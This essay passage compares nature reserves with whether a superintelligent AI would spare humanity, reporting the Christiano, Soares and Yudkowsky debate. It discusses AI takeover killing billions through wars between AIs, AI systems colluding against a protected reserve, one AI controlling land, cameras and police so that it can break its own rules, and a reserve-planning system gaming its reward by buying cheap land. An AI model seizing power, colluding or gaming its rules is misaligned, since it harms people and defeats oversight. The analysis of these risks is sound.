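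The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment on Soares's post that a very slight liking might be enough for an AI to spare people. He estimated that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion, so even a faint preference for keeping people alive would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature and on many other things that bring them no profit.

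Christiano still thought there was about a 50 percent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people, and that the most likely cause would be a war between AI systems. A few days' delay hardly matters to an AI without rivals, but it could decide a war, so each side might take resources that people need to survive. Carl Shulman, who largely agreed with Christiano, answered Soares's point about a second superintelligence by arguing that even several AI guards for every person would use few resources compared with feeding that person.

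Yudkowsky thinks it would be as hard to make an AI care slightly about people as to make it care completely. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, he compares this to running Windows 11 on a computer only a small fraction of the time, which still requires somebody to write all of Windows 11. The point is fair if engineers have to specify human welfare exactly, but less convincing if AI systems pick up some concern for people from training, as people seem to have acquired some concern for animals without anyone designing it. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly nice?*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the dispute as unresolved.

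Soares's strongest reply to Christiano draws on conservation. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But people who decide to preserve nature might also change it, for instance to end wild animals' suffering or to suit their own taste. An AI that treated people this way could end up preserving an imitation of humanity. People like Horta, who would intervene in nature, and people who would kill possums to save a forest have sincere motives but do not ask the animals, and an AI with equally sincere motives might not ask people.

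### What a small share would include

A tiny share of an AI's resources could be enormous for people. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), by Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes hypothetical digital minds that could turn resources into well-being much more efficiently than people can. For someone who wanted only the greatest total well-being, giving those minds 99.99 percent of resources and people 0.01 percent would be almost as good as giving the minds everything. With that share, people could still be far richer than they are now if AI had made the economy grow enough. Even 0.01 percent of the Sun's output is about 220,000 times what reaches the Earth.

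The same people could also survive on very little. Yudkowsky calculates that eight billion human bodies, at 100 watts each, run on 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, though growing food would take much more. An AI that cared only about keeping people alive might therefore decide that they don't need a whole planet. Soares mentions an alien zoo and a "spare asteroid-turned-computer" as possible futures for humanity, and the asteroid would be an extreme example of residual land.

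A reserve sized for human survival might have no room for other species. In this debate, Yudkowsky, Soares and Christiano use horses, cows and pets mainly as comparisons. A share that an AI set aside "for humanity" would help otters only if it were large enough to include rivers and people were free to use some of it for otters.

People might also lose a share after receiving it. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked how dogs could own property when anyone could cheat them out of all of it. The reader expected AI systems to outwit people just as easily and suggested a guaranteed income so that a bad deal would not ruin anyone permanently. Te Urewera has a similar safeguard, since nobody can sell or mortgage the forest.

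### How far land is a guide

None of these writers argues from the record of nature reserves, so any lesson from that record for AI is an inference. The two situations differ most obviously in how much must be given up. The world could lose a large part of its harvest by reserving half of the land, whereas Christiano estimates that sparing humanity would take at most a billionth of an AI's resources. People who like wildlife still clear forests because they need farmland, and a superintelligence might never face so hard a choice.

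However, a low cost has not always protected reserves, as the attempt to reopen the Pacific monument to fishing shows. Reserves are also vulnerable in emergencies. The war in Ukraine led the European Union to suspend its fallow rule, and the war between AI systems that Christiano fears would be a much larger emergency.

Unlike wild animals, people can also still bargain, because they decide how to build AI systems and what to let those systems control. The Tūhoe and their neighbours may be a closer comparison than otters. They won a legal reserve in the 1890s but could not stop Parliament from repealing the law in 1922. A promise that people get from AI companies or AI systems today would have to survive a similar loss of bargaining power.

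Better monitoring would make some promises to protect land easier to enforce. AI systems could watch every reserve on Earth through satellites, cameras and microphones for much less than human patrols cost. Conservationists could then measure much more of what protection achieves. But detecting a violation helps only if somebody is willing and able to stop it. When an American president shrinks a national monument, opponents can still turn to the courts or to voters. If a single AI system, or the company that controlled it, owned the land, ran the cameras and commanded the police, nobody could stop it from breaking its own rules.

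Dividing those powers among several AI systems might help. One system could control most of the resources while another, with different owners, protected the reserved share. This would work only if the second system were strong enough to resist the first and had no reason to make a deal with whoever controlled the other resources at the expense of the reserve's inhabitants. Dividing the powers would also create the kind of rivalry that Christiano thinks is most likely to get people killed.

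Engineers might be able to build an AI system that keeps protecting a reserve whatever its later owners want. That commitment would be harder to break than a law, which a later parliament can repeal. Nobody has shown that they can do this reliably with a system more capable than its designers. If engineers could, they would also make any mistakes in the commitment permanent. An AI built in 1982 to divide the world's land according to the best professional opinion might have kept 10 percent for nature and given people the rest forever. A guaranteed minimum that later generations could raise would be safer than a fixed division, provided they still had land left to add.

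The wording of the guarantee would matter as much as its permanence. When CAPTAIN was rewarded for the area it protected, it bought cheap land with few species. A far more capable system could find ways to satisfy a badly chosen rule with far fewer resources. If the rule required only that humans survive, 800 gigawatts of power and an asteroid might be enough to satisfy it.
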